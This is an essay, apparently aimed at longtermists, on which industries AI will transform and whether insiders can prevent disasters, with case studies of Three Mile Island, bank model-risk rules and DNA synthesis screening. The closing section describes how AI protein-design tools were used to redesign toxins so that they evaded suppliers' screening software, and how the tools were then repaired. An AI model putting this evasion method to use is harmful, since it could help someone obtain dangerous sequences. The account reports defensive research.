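Surveys of businesses help check these predictions. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they have used AI in any part of the business. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. It was 25.0 per cent by 1 November, though the Bureau had reworded the question by then. In Britain the share rose from 16 to 32 per cent in a year, according to Ingham (2026) in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

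The industries that use AI most are mostly the ones that the exposure measures would predict. In early May, 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector (software, publishing and the like) used AI, compared with 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and only about 14 per cent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures don't list law separately, but it is part of professional services. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) found that workers in that sector and in finance report using generative AI at work more than those in the other large sectors it tracked.

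Lower in the ranking, the order of industries depends on the data source. In the Census figures, health care is slightly ahead of the average American business and well ahead of retail, though it would be a slow adopter if exposure were a good guide. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts health care behind both retail and manufacturing. It uses payment records from Ramp, a financial services company, which cover what firms pay AI companies but not free tools or AI features inside other software. Health care may rank lower in these records because many clinics get their AI through software they already had.

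All these surveys count any firm that uses AI, whether or not AI is transforming its work. An estate agent who uses a chatbot to write to tenants counts the same as a bank that lets AI decide who gets a loan. In the British survey, real estate had the second highest rate of AI use, at 45 per cent, ahead of finance at 39 per cent. But Ingham reports that the most common use across all industries was administration, and that only 14 per cent of firms rated AI as very important or critical to how they work.

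Answers to more detailed questions give the same impression. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey, from roughly a tenth of the businesses asked. Of the firms that used AI, 66 per cent used it only to help people with their tasks, and 57 per cent used it in three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing. Production and distribution were among the parts least likely to use it. AI had led 2 per cent of firms to cut jobs. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

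Counting firms understates AI's reach because most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use at 18 per cent of firms in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by staff numbers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60 per cent. These firms' decisions are the most likely to matter in the long run, so a longtermist should pay more attention to them than to the national average.

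The surveys are also limited as forecasts. The executives Yotzov and colleagues questioned expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut jobs by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, both modest changes. But they answered by early 2026, AI has improved a great deal since, and running a company gives no special insight into what AI will be able to do in 2029. The case that transformation is near depends on forecasts of AI progress, which the adoption data cannot yet confirm or refute.

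Premise 1 is therefore fairly easy to accept for finance, law and most other office work over a career of several decades, so it is little help in choosing between them.

It can also exclude industries that belong on the list. AI can change an industry from outside, by helping a DNA supplier's customers design something dangerous or helping attackers break into a power company. Neither change would appear in an exposure score or a survey of firms' own AI use, so the premise should also cover changes in the dangers an industry faces.

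### Four tests for a key industry

One test is whether AI will change the industry soon, in this broader sense. Finding the industries where an insider might affect the long-term future requires three more tests.

One question is how bad an industry's worst failures would be and how long they would last. To answer it, it helps to name a specific failure, such as a forged order to a drone fleet or a bank whose staff no longer know how to lend without AI, and ask who could repair the damage and how long that would take. Calling finance or energy "critical" is too vague. If the company could repair the damage within a year, the failure is unlikely to matter in a century, however expensive it is.

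Another test is how few firms or people control the outcome. If five equally important companies dominate an industry, an insider who persuades hers to adopt a safeguard has covered a fifth of the industry. In an industry of 10,000 equal companies, she would have covered 0.01 per cent. Competitors can also agree on a common rule more easily when there are few of them, which is essential when one careless supplier could undo everybody else's precautions. However, a job at a dominant company is harder to get, and a junior employee there may have no say in anything important.

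The remaining test is neglectedness, measured by how many people already work on the particular failure rather than how many safety staff the industry employs. Some problems are neglected because they are unimportant, so adding up an industry's scores on each test would be misleading. If an industry's worst failure would do little lasting harm, being the only person trying to prevent it is not worth much to a longtermist.

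The table shows how six industries rate on the four tests. "High" always means the test favours joining the industry. The ratings are the author's judgement, and someone who knows one of these industries well may have good reason to change them.

| Industry | AI will change it soon | Worst failure is grave and lasting | Few firms or people decide | Few people work on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
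| Law | High: research and drafting are mostly work with text | Low: appeals and new laws can correct most mistakes | Low: thousands of firms choose their own tools | Medium: many lawyers check AI's accuracy, but fewer work on the legal status of AI systems |
| Customer service | High: AI can answer many routine enquiries | Low: companies can hire and train people again | Low: almost every large company decides for itself | Low: governments, unions and economists already study job losses |
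| Finance | High: exposure and actual use are both near the top | Medium: central banks can contain most crashes, but a gradual loss of human control might last | Medium: a few payment networks and very large banks matter most, among many smaller lenders | Medium: large departments handle fraud and crashes, but few people work on the gradual loss of control |
| Gene synthesis | High: AI could help customers design dangerous sequences | High: an engineered pandemic could kill most people | High: the suppliers are specialised and could agree on common checks | Medium: a small group of specialists already works on screening orders |
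| Electricity supply | Medium: AI helps attackers and grid planners, but power stations and cables change slowly | Medium: a blackout could kill many people, but the country would probably rebuild | High: a single operator usually balances each grid | Medium: many engineers work on cyberattacks, but few on running a grid without AI |
| Defence | High: armed forces want AI for drones, intelligence and planning | High: an automated army could help a small group seize power permanently | High: a few ministries and contractors make the main decisions | Medium: many people study accidents and the laws of war, but fewer study AI-assisted coups |

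Gene synthesis and defence do best, although neither would place high in a ranking by exposure. Law and securities trading, which topped the 2023 ranking, do worse.

The evidence behind these ratings varies in quality. Business surveys leave out armed forces, so defence's rating for change depends on what militaries say they want and on arguments about what AI could do for them. There is some evidence for electricity supply. According to data.europa.eu, the European Union's data portal, the share of European companies using AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20.0 per cent in 2025, and use was relatively high among electricity and other utility companies. Those companies could be using AI in control rooms or for billing, and only the first use would have much effect on the risk of blackouts.

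Longtermists are most likely to disagree about finance's second rating. Someone who thinks people could take lending decisions back from AI whenever they chose would lower it to "low", which would make finance look much like law. If they instead expected the loss of control to be permanent, they would raise it to "high" and might reasonably prefer working at a bank to working at a power company.

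An industry's rating is also an average over very different jobs. Most lawyers will never work on a question that matters in a hundred years, but a few will help decide whether AI systems can own property or sign contracts, and those rules could last a long time. For someone who can get one of these jobs, the work itself matters more than law's place in the table. Similarly, there is little longtermist reason to take a job in a defence company's payroll office, whatever the industry's rating.

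### Why customer service is not a key industry

Customer service is the clearest example of an industry that AI may transform without much effect on the distant future. Researchers often disagree about which occupations are most exposed to AI, but three measures with quite different methods all rank telemarketers first or second. The work is conversation, much of it scripted, and companies have a strong financial reason to automate it.

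By October 2026, call centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. Of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier.

The timing of the decline fits the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove they caused it, and some evidence points the other way. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) found that outsourcing was still growing in the Philippines, where it employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, though that figure includes many office and computer jobs as well as phone work. Steele and Cruz describe an experiment with about 5,000 call centre workers in which AI-generated suggestions raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14 per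 cent, with the largest gains among the less skilled.

AI may be reducing the number of calls that people answer while making it easier to move the remaining ones abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour can move more easily between countries when language is less of a barrier. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. If something similar is happening with phone calls, Filipino workers may be gaining jobs that other countries are losing, at least until AI can handle the calls by itself.

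The harm to workers is real in any case. Revelio Labs points out that call centres have been one of the most reliable ways into formal office work in poorer countries. A young person who would have started there may not find another way in. Helping these workers is a worthwhile career, but we lack a reason to think that the harm would still matter generations from now.

The industry does badly on the other tests too. The worst thing an AI system is likely to do in a call centre is give thousands of customers wrong answers or help somebody defraud them. The company can then switch it off, hire people and train them in weeks or months, whereas people at a grid operator or in a lending department need years to build the skills to work without AI. Control is also spread across thousands of companies. An insider who persuaded her employer to keep its human staff would protect those jobs for a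 while, but the other companies would go on making their own decisions, and a cheaper competitor might soon force her employer to reconsider.

Someone could object that call centres shouldn't be considered in isolation. If AI removes jobs throughout the economy within a few years, millions of people could lose their income and status at about the same time. Some might support a leader who promised to restore order, and he might then dismantle the courts and elections that could remove him. With AI to run his police and army, he might never lose power. On this view, call centres matter because the job losses begin there.

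Each step of the argument is possible, so longtermists have reason to take it seriously. But call centre employment has so far fallen by about 2 per cent a year, which is slow enough for many workers to leave by retiring or changing jobs. The political danger would be greater if employment fell much faster and in many kinds of work at once. The Census survey shows little sign of that, though its figures on job cuts are from last winter.

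Even if the whole argument is right, it is a weak reason to work in customer service. The lasting harm comes when somebody seizes power, and by then call centres would account for only a small part of the unemployment that helped them do it. An insider could give governments more time to prepare by publishing early, honest figures on how many calls AI handles and what happens to the staff, but economists can already do much of this from outside with data like Revelio Labs'. Someone who fears political collapse would have more influence over it by working on unemployment benefits, election law or control of the armed forces.

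## What a person inside an industry can do early

Premise 3 is that someone inside a key industry can foresee its problems early enough to act. Choosing the right industry is little use to a person who learns of its problems only when everyone else does. The best-known reason to doubt this premise comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

### Collingridge's dilemma

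To prevent a technology's harms, people have to foresee them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that they rarely can. When a technology is new, they could change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Now the pollution is well known, but whole cities depend on cars.

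Collingridge thought trying to predict better was hopeless. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily. A hospital might follow this advice by renting an AI system for a year and using it on one ward, while the other wards keep the old procedure.

Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing can't tell how much of it to buy. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of petrol cars, because by 1990 people had decades of experience with cars. He thinks we can make some useful predictions about most technologies.

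*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) quotes the verdict that commentators and experts of every kind have "an almost unblemished record of incorrectly forecasting" the long-run consequences of new technologies. But someone inside an industry can ask a narrower question than how AI will change the world.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, helps explain why the smaller question is easier. Regulators have done well when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. For instance, a factory may use an untried process, but chemists already know what its fumes will do. Regulators have also done well with nuclear plants and airliners, where accidents are hard to predict but a few competent organisations can add many layers of protection. They have struggled when the harm worked in a new way, when it depended on how people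 reacted, or when the technology was too loosely defined for anyone to be sure what to control. The article puts AI in the last group.

AI as a whole belongs there, but a particular use of it may not. A grid engineer can ask what would happen if AI software underestimated demand by a tenth on the coldest evening of the year. Her colleagues have known for decades how a power shortage becomes a blackout, so the harm is familiar even though the technology is new. A banker worried about humans gradually losing control over lending has a harder task, because that process depends on how thousands of firms and millions of people respond. Working in a bank may not make him much better at predicting it. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for technical failures and misuse than for slow social change.

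### What insiders know, and whether it helps

Much of what insiders know is not written down. A nurse knows the order in which things happen on her ward, and that kind of knowledge could have exposed the flaw in Epic's sepsis tool. The think tank Demos Helsinki points out that, early on, the only people who know a technology's likely consequences may be those closely involved in developing it. This gives staff at AI companies an advantage over staff at the hospitals and banks that buy from them, but the buyers' staff are often the first to see what a product does in real work.

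Insiders also hear about near-misses, failures that could have caused a disaster but didn't. The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is a good case for judging how much warning near-misses can give.

In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened to relieve pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They thought the system had too much water in it and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The reactor core partly melted.

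Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the staff closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so no serious harm followed.

At least three people saw the danger in time, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked for clearer instructions to operators 13 months before the accident. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the same problem and sent his report to Babcock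 & Wilcox, which took nine months to reply. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC alerted the companies that ran the plants. The President's Commission concluded that acting on the first of these warnings could have prevented the accident.

With hindsight, the investigators knew which warnings to look for. A fair test would also count engineers' warnings about accidents that never happened. Even so, these three people described a specific mistake about a year before operators made it, which is strong evidence that insiders can foresee some disasters. They failed at the other half of premise 3, because they could not get anyone to change the operators' instructions.

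### Means of action

An insider's influence depends on her job. Managers who buy software can act earliest. Before they sign a contract, they can refuse the product, limit what it may do, or insist on test results and an easy way to cancel. A grid operator might buy AI to forecast demand but not to control switches. Once staff have reorganised their work around a system, the same demands are much harder to meet, as Collingridge would have expected.

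Engineers, clinical safety officers and other testers decide what tests a system must pass before people rely on it. They can delay a launch or force a redesign, though they seldom choose what the company builds. Cuéllar and colleagues recommend rigorous methods such as randomised trials before wide use in high-stakes fields, and monitoring afterwards to catch what the trials missed. Nuclear engineers cannot run randomised trials of meltdowns, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The UCLA Anderson Review reports on a study that found this method had safety benefits at nuclear plants. The study suggests the benefits could be at least as large in other industries, which have paid less attention to safety.

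An assessment helps only if people use it, though. A 1974 government study implied that the United States should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island by 1979, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made no systematic use of it.

Operations managers can keep manual fallbacks by paying for the equipment and having staff practise with it. This limits the damage when AI fails and makes it realistic to switch the AI off. Three Mile Island had a manual control for bypassing the equipment that probably started the accident, but workers could barely reach it and had to strain awkwardly to use it. A bank's fallback would be about as poor if it kept employees who once approved loans by hand but never let them do it.

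Safety officers can share incident reports, usually once the lawyers agree, so that other companies can learn from a near-miss. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the manufacturer had not told its customers. Companies that receive reports also need someone competent with time to read them. The President's Commission found that at Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. Passing the reports on sometimes took months, and the training department gave only one two-hour class a year on what other plants had learned.

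Engineers who sit on standards committees can turn a lesson from an accident into a requirement for everyone. One obvious lesson from Three Mile Island was that a control-room light should show whether a valve is closed, not just whether a signal was sent to close it. A standard for AI agents could similarly require a record of what an agent did, separate from the agent's own account.

Compliance staff and technical specialists can advise regulators, who often know less about a new product than the companies selling it. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, consider this expertise essential to financial rule-making, but warn that providing it gives companies another way to lobby for special treatment. Regulators are therefore likely to question whether a bank employee's advice serves the bank.

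Security engineers and company founders can protect firms other than their own by building defensive products, such as software that detects cloned voices in calls to a bank. The specialists who repair the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA do this kind of work. People can do it without their rivals' permission as long as they find customers.

Finally, any employee can report wrongdoing to a manager, a regulator or a journalist, at some risk of retaliation. Reports to regulators and journalists give outsiders facts they could not get otherwise, which matters most when a company knows about a harm and carries on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of tobacco companies, which kept selling cigarettes after their own research showed that smoking caused cancer. Warning those executives would not have helped, because they already knew. Internal reports can also be ignored.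 A control-room operator at Three Mile Island complained about the room's problems a year before the accident, but the company did nothing, and it had no group responsible for employees' safety concerns.

Many of these powers come with seniority. A new graduate can test a system or report a near-miss within months, but she may wait ten years for control of a budget or a seat on a standards committee. If AI transforms the industry within five years, she will have to work through people who already have that authority.

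### How the nuclear industry inspected itself

The warnings had not persuaded the American companies that ran nuclear plants to act, but the accident did. They were afraid that one more accident anywhere would close every plant in the country. One chief executive said, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined within a year.

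INPO's teams visit each plant to assess its staff, equipment, procedures and management. They had done more than 1,200 of these reviews by 2010. Once a year INPO gathers the chief executives in a closed room and shows them how every company's plants scored, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive who had been through it called this "management by embarrassment".

INPO's reports worked better once they were private. At first, INPO sent them to the whole industry, and inspectors softened their criticism because chief executives were nervous about who would read it. It then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and Taylor and Wolak quote a later head of INPO as saying that discussions became more candid.

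The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much pressure INPO could apply. Its inspectors found that managers there would not enforce standards, and found serious problems again a year later. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the owner's chief executive and met him privately, but another inspection found little improvement. INPO then assembled a panel from across the industry, whose criticism was so harsh that the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes. However, the owner was also under pressure from the NRC. Peach Bottom was among the plants that the NRC shut down for long periods in the late 1980s, so the owner was already losing money.

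Plants did become safer to operate. David and colleagues studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991, looking for unplanned outages. Most of these begin with a scram, a rapid shutdown that puts extreme stress on equipment and can set off further failures. A simple count would mislead, because a plant that is switched off can't have an outage, and because the risk changes with the time since the last restart. So they estimated the hazard, which is the risk of an unplanned outage at a given moment if the plant has run without one until then. Their model is

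h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx)

h₀(t) is the pattern of risk over time after a restart, which all plants share, *a* is a number for each plant and period, and bx adjusts for factors such as the time since refuelling. A change in *a* shows whether a plant became more or less likely to fail in otherwise similar conditions. Relative to an average risk of 1 in 1976–79, the average was 0.80 in 1980–85 and 0.51 in 1986–91 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.56). Risk fell most at the plants where it had been highest.

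The United States also hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island. It had a little over 400 reactor-years of operation before the accident and has had more than 4,000 since, so at that rate it would have had about ten more. But a rate based on a single accident could easily be several times too high, so the outage figures are better evidence.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. After the accident, the NRC also required better control rooms and better training, and it inspected plants more often. David and colleagues compare plants before and after the accident, so they cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. They describe the safety effort as led by the NRC. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) likewise treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in government regulation. The Nation's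 *After Three Mile Island* credits an earlier group, the protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

Mergers and competitive electricity markets mostly came after 1991, too late to explain the fall that David and colleagues measured. Taylor and Wolak suggest that these changes gave owners more skill and more reason to keep plants running, so they may have contributed to later gains. For example, the NRC found that plants had to activate their safety systems about a tenth as often around 2007 as in 1985.

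Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that today's safety record is possible because of INPO, whose reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Nieh has also defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, so he has a reason to praise INPO. The commentator Devanney goes further and argues that plants would run just as well without the NRC. Nobody has tested this, because INPO has always had the backing of a regulator with the legal power to close a plant.

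Even together, the two bodies did not fix everything. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by a group that monitors the US government, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still outstanding across at least 62 plants. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit for better training and for pressure on the worst plants, but the evidence doesn't show exactly how much.

### Model-risk rules and AI in banks

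In banking, regulators acted first. Banks use mathematical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011, American regulators issued SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that Delcourt cites as a precedent. It advised banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people other than the developers check them, and keep checking them while they were in use.

The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism that can change the outcome. Critics need the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective, and the standing in the organisation to get the faults corrected. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had the expertise but lacked the standing.

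On 17 April 2026, three banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge, but the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old version.

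The new guidance covers many AI models, including the machine-learning systems that score loan applications. A large bank that follows it will list such a system in its inventory and have specialists test it, usually before first use. The bank will then compare the system's predictions with what borrowers do. If a supplier built the system and won't reveal the code, the bank should still find out how it works and whether it performs well. An urgent business need can justify using a model before the tests are finished, with extra limits or closer monitoring.

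The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The agencies expect each bank to work out suitable controls for itself, so one bank may test an AI agent as thoroughly as a credit model while another gives it to staff after a short trial. Banks publish little about how their models fail, so outsiders can't easily tell which approach is more common or whether the 2011 guidance reduced failures.

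The agencies face Collingridge's dilemma. They are waiting until they understand AI agents better, but by then banks may have rebuilt whole departments around the agents. In the meantime, an insider can help write her own bank's rules and keep a careful record of what its agents get wrong. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the agencies said in April that they would ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. A bank with such a record could give them information that outsiders don't have.

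The 2011 guidance came too late for the mortgage models that failed before the 2008 financial crisis, but it came before banks began to adopt machine learning. When they did, many already had teams whose job was to question models. Guidance alone is weak protection, though. One document the agencies withdrew in 2026 had advised bank examiners on credit-scoring models since 1997, a decade before so many mortgages went bad.

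### Ignored warnings before 2008

Some people inside the mortgage business saw the trouble well in advance. Richard Bowen, a senior manager at Citigroup, oversaw checks on the mortgages it bought from other lenders. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American investigation, that in mid-2006 he had found defects in more than 60 per cent of the mortgages the bank was buying and selling on. Bowen warned his managers repeatedly, but by 2007 the defective share was over 80 per cent. In November 2007, a year before the government had to rescue Citigroup, he emailed the bank's most senior people, including Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary.

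David Andrukonis had a more powerful position, as chief risk officer of Freddie Mac, one of two large government-sponsored companies that bought mortgages from lenders. In 2004 he advised against buying loans made to people whose income and savings nobody had checked. House prices kept rising for about two years after his warning, so he must have looked wrong for a long time. Freddie Mac went on buying risky loans, and the government took it over in September 2008.

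Going to the regulators might not have helped. Taylor and Wolak describe how Fannie Mae, the other giant, found jobs for the friends and relatives of elected officials, paid famous economists to argue that it was no serious risk to taxpayers, and persuaded officials to have critical reports rewritten. In 2003 the Treasury Secretary, John Snow, proposed a new agency to supervise the company, but Congress did not create one until July 2008. Taylor and Wolak found no such hard evidence of improper influence at the big banks, but they note that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the power to object to Citigroup's hidden risks in 2006 but did not use it.

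If Citigroup had listened to Bowen and stopped buying bad mortgages in 2006, it would have lost less money, but the lenders could have sold many of the same loans to somebody else. To protect the economy, Bowen would have needed the other buyers to stop too.

### Why INPO worked and the warnings failed

Taylor and Wolak's main explanation is that an accident at one nuclear plant threatens the owners of all the others, because countries can get electricity from other sources. No country can do without banks, so governments rescue the industry after a crisis. Nuclear companies also had less to gain from taking risks, because regulators limited what they could charge, whereas risky mortgages made banks a lot of money for years. An insider could therefore ask whether a competitor's mistake would badly hurt her employer. If so, she can argue that common rules are in the company's own interest.

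That argument can weaken over time. INPO is voluntary, and Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme to test new kinds of reactor was in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. A consultant and former NRC official said newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape. An industry that AI is transforming will probably attract many newcomers.

INPO also had direct access to the people in charge, and ignoring it could have serious consequences. It presented its findings to chief executives in front of their rivals, insurers consult its standards when they set premiums, and the NRC could close a plant. Bowen could only appeal to his managers and send emails. Being more senior might not have been enough, since Andrukonis was about as senior as a risk specialist can be and still had no way to penalize Freddie Mac for ignoring him.

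But INPO followed an accident, and the 2011 banking guidance followed a financial crisis. A White House commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling in response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (Claims Journal, 2010). These cases show that insiders can reform an industry soon after a disaster. They are not evidence that insiders can do so beforehand, and the warnings before Three Mile Island and the 2008 crisis suggest that it is difficult.

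Preparation can still prove useful later. The utilities had set up a joint research institute before Three Mile Island, and after the accident its engineers helped write the standard safety guidelines that plants adopted. If a security engineer already has a tested plan when a rival suffers a serious AI failure, she may achieve more in a month than in the previous five years.

Longtermists can't rely on this approach for the worst disasters. Three Mile Island was a lucky warning, because it cost more than a billion dollars and frightened the public but released too little radiation for experts to expect any deaths. Engineered pandemics might give no such warning, so people working to prevent them have to get companies to act on smaller incidents, or on tests that show what an attacker could do.

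They may also have less time than the nuclear industry did. Most of the fall in outage risk came after 1985, more than six years after the accident. Someone who expects AI to transform her industry within five years might do better to start with contract terms, tests and manual fallbacks, which a single company can change in months, than with a new inspection body.

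## Two cases: gene synthesis and internet encryption

The reforms in nuclear power and banking followed disasters, but gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, improved a safety check after a computer test that harmed nobody. In 2023, scientists at Microsoft used AI to redesign a deadly toxin, and the companies' software for spotting dangerous orders missed nearly all of the new versions. The companies had a first fix within about two weeks.

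Internet encryption is a less clear-cut case. In December 2026, two AI companies announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that keeps online data secret. A defence already existed, but cryptographers had designed it against quantum computers, and many organisations were years from finishing the switch to it.

In each case it matters who acted, from what job and for what reason, and whether a longtermist's presence made any difference.

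### Why DNA suppliers check their orders

A scientist who wants to study a protein needs a strand of DNA that encodes it. She sends the sequence to a synthesis company, which mails her the DNA within days, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that short strands can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and that gene-length strands take about a week. Some laboratories now print their own DNA on benchtop machines.

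The same service could supply part of a virus or the gene for a toxin, so careful suppliers compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and also check the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the customer check covers the buyer's identity and institution, and whether the stated purpose is plausible. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a piece of a dangerous virus, while a stranger with no laboratory probably doesn't.

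These checks began voluntarily. In 2002, scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, which made the danger hard to ignore. Private groups wrote screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The American government had rules for researchers who worked with modified DNA but no guidance for the companies that sold it, so in 2009 leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common procedure (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). The government issued its first guidance a year later, and that was voluntary too.

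This history counts against premise 4, that an industry will not solve its problems unprompted. The companies acted before any attack or law. But the consortium has only a little over 40 members. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a few suppliers dominate the market for complex genes.

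Screening may not need to cover every supplier. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, by the think tank IFP, estimates that screening would meaningfully reduce the risk once roughly 80 per cent of commercial suppliers did it, provided that attackers could not tell which ones did. By 2030, the non-profit Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have about a 72 per cent chance of failing (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who could identify a careless supplier could still get around the others' precautions.

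### How Microsoft tested the screening

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete example. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist trained in protein engineering, whether free AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that screening software would miss it.

Microsoft compares the method to paraphrasing a sentence. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order largely determines the shape it folds into, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. AI design tools can propose a different sequence that should fold into nearly the same shape. The screening software looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so it could miss a version that had been changed enough.

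Wittmann and Horvitz generated thousands of versions of ricin, a poison from castor beans, and asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them. Nearly all passed. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tested his own product with 10,000 altered versions of a toxin. They went through "like a hot knife through butter", he said in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

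Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) then published a much larger study in Science. They generated about 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls, and 10 viral proteins. They tested four screening tools on these versions, before and after repairs to the tools.

Nobody made any of these proteins, so the team had to estimate which designs would work. They predicted each design's shape by computer, then scored the design on how realistic the prediction looked and how closely it matched the original protein. Designs that scored high on both were the most likely to be dangerous, so they were the most important for the software to catch.

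Before the repairs, the tools varied widely. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one flagged about 23 per cent of the toxic variants and that detection of some ricin variants fell to zero. After the repairs, Ticong reports, average detection rose to 72 per cent. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* gives a much better result, with the repaired tools missing about 3 per cent.

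The two figures probably describe different groups of designs. Ticong adds that the repaired tools caught nearly all of the most hazardous ones, which would fit a 3 per cent miss rate for the designs most likely to work and a higher rate for the rest. The lower rate matters more, because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless even if the tools miss it, but that rate depends on a computer prediction of which toxins work.

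Later work by the same team gives more reason to trust the repair. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the four tools could still recognise redesigned sequences after they were cut into short pieces. Two did this well without further changes. Another missed too many dangerous pieces, and the fourth raised too many false alarms, which make a tool less useful to suppliers. Upgraded versions of both did better. The team also cites a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggested that it is hard to use current design tools to make a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software.

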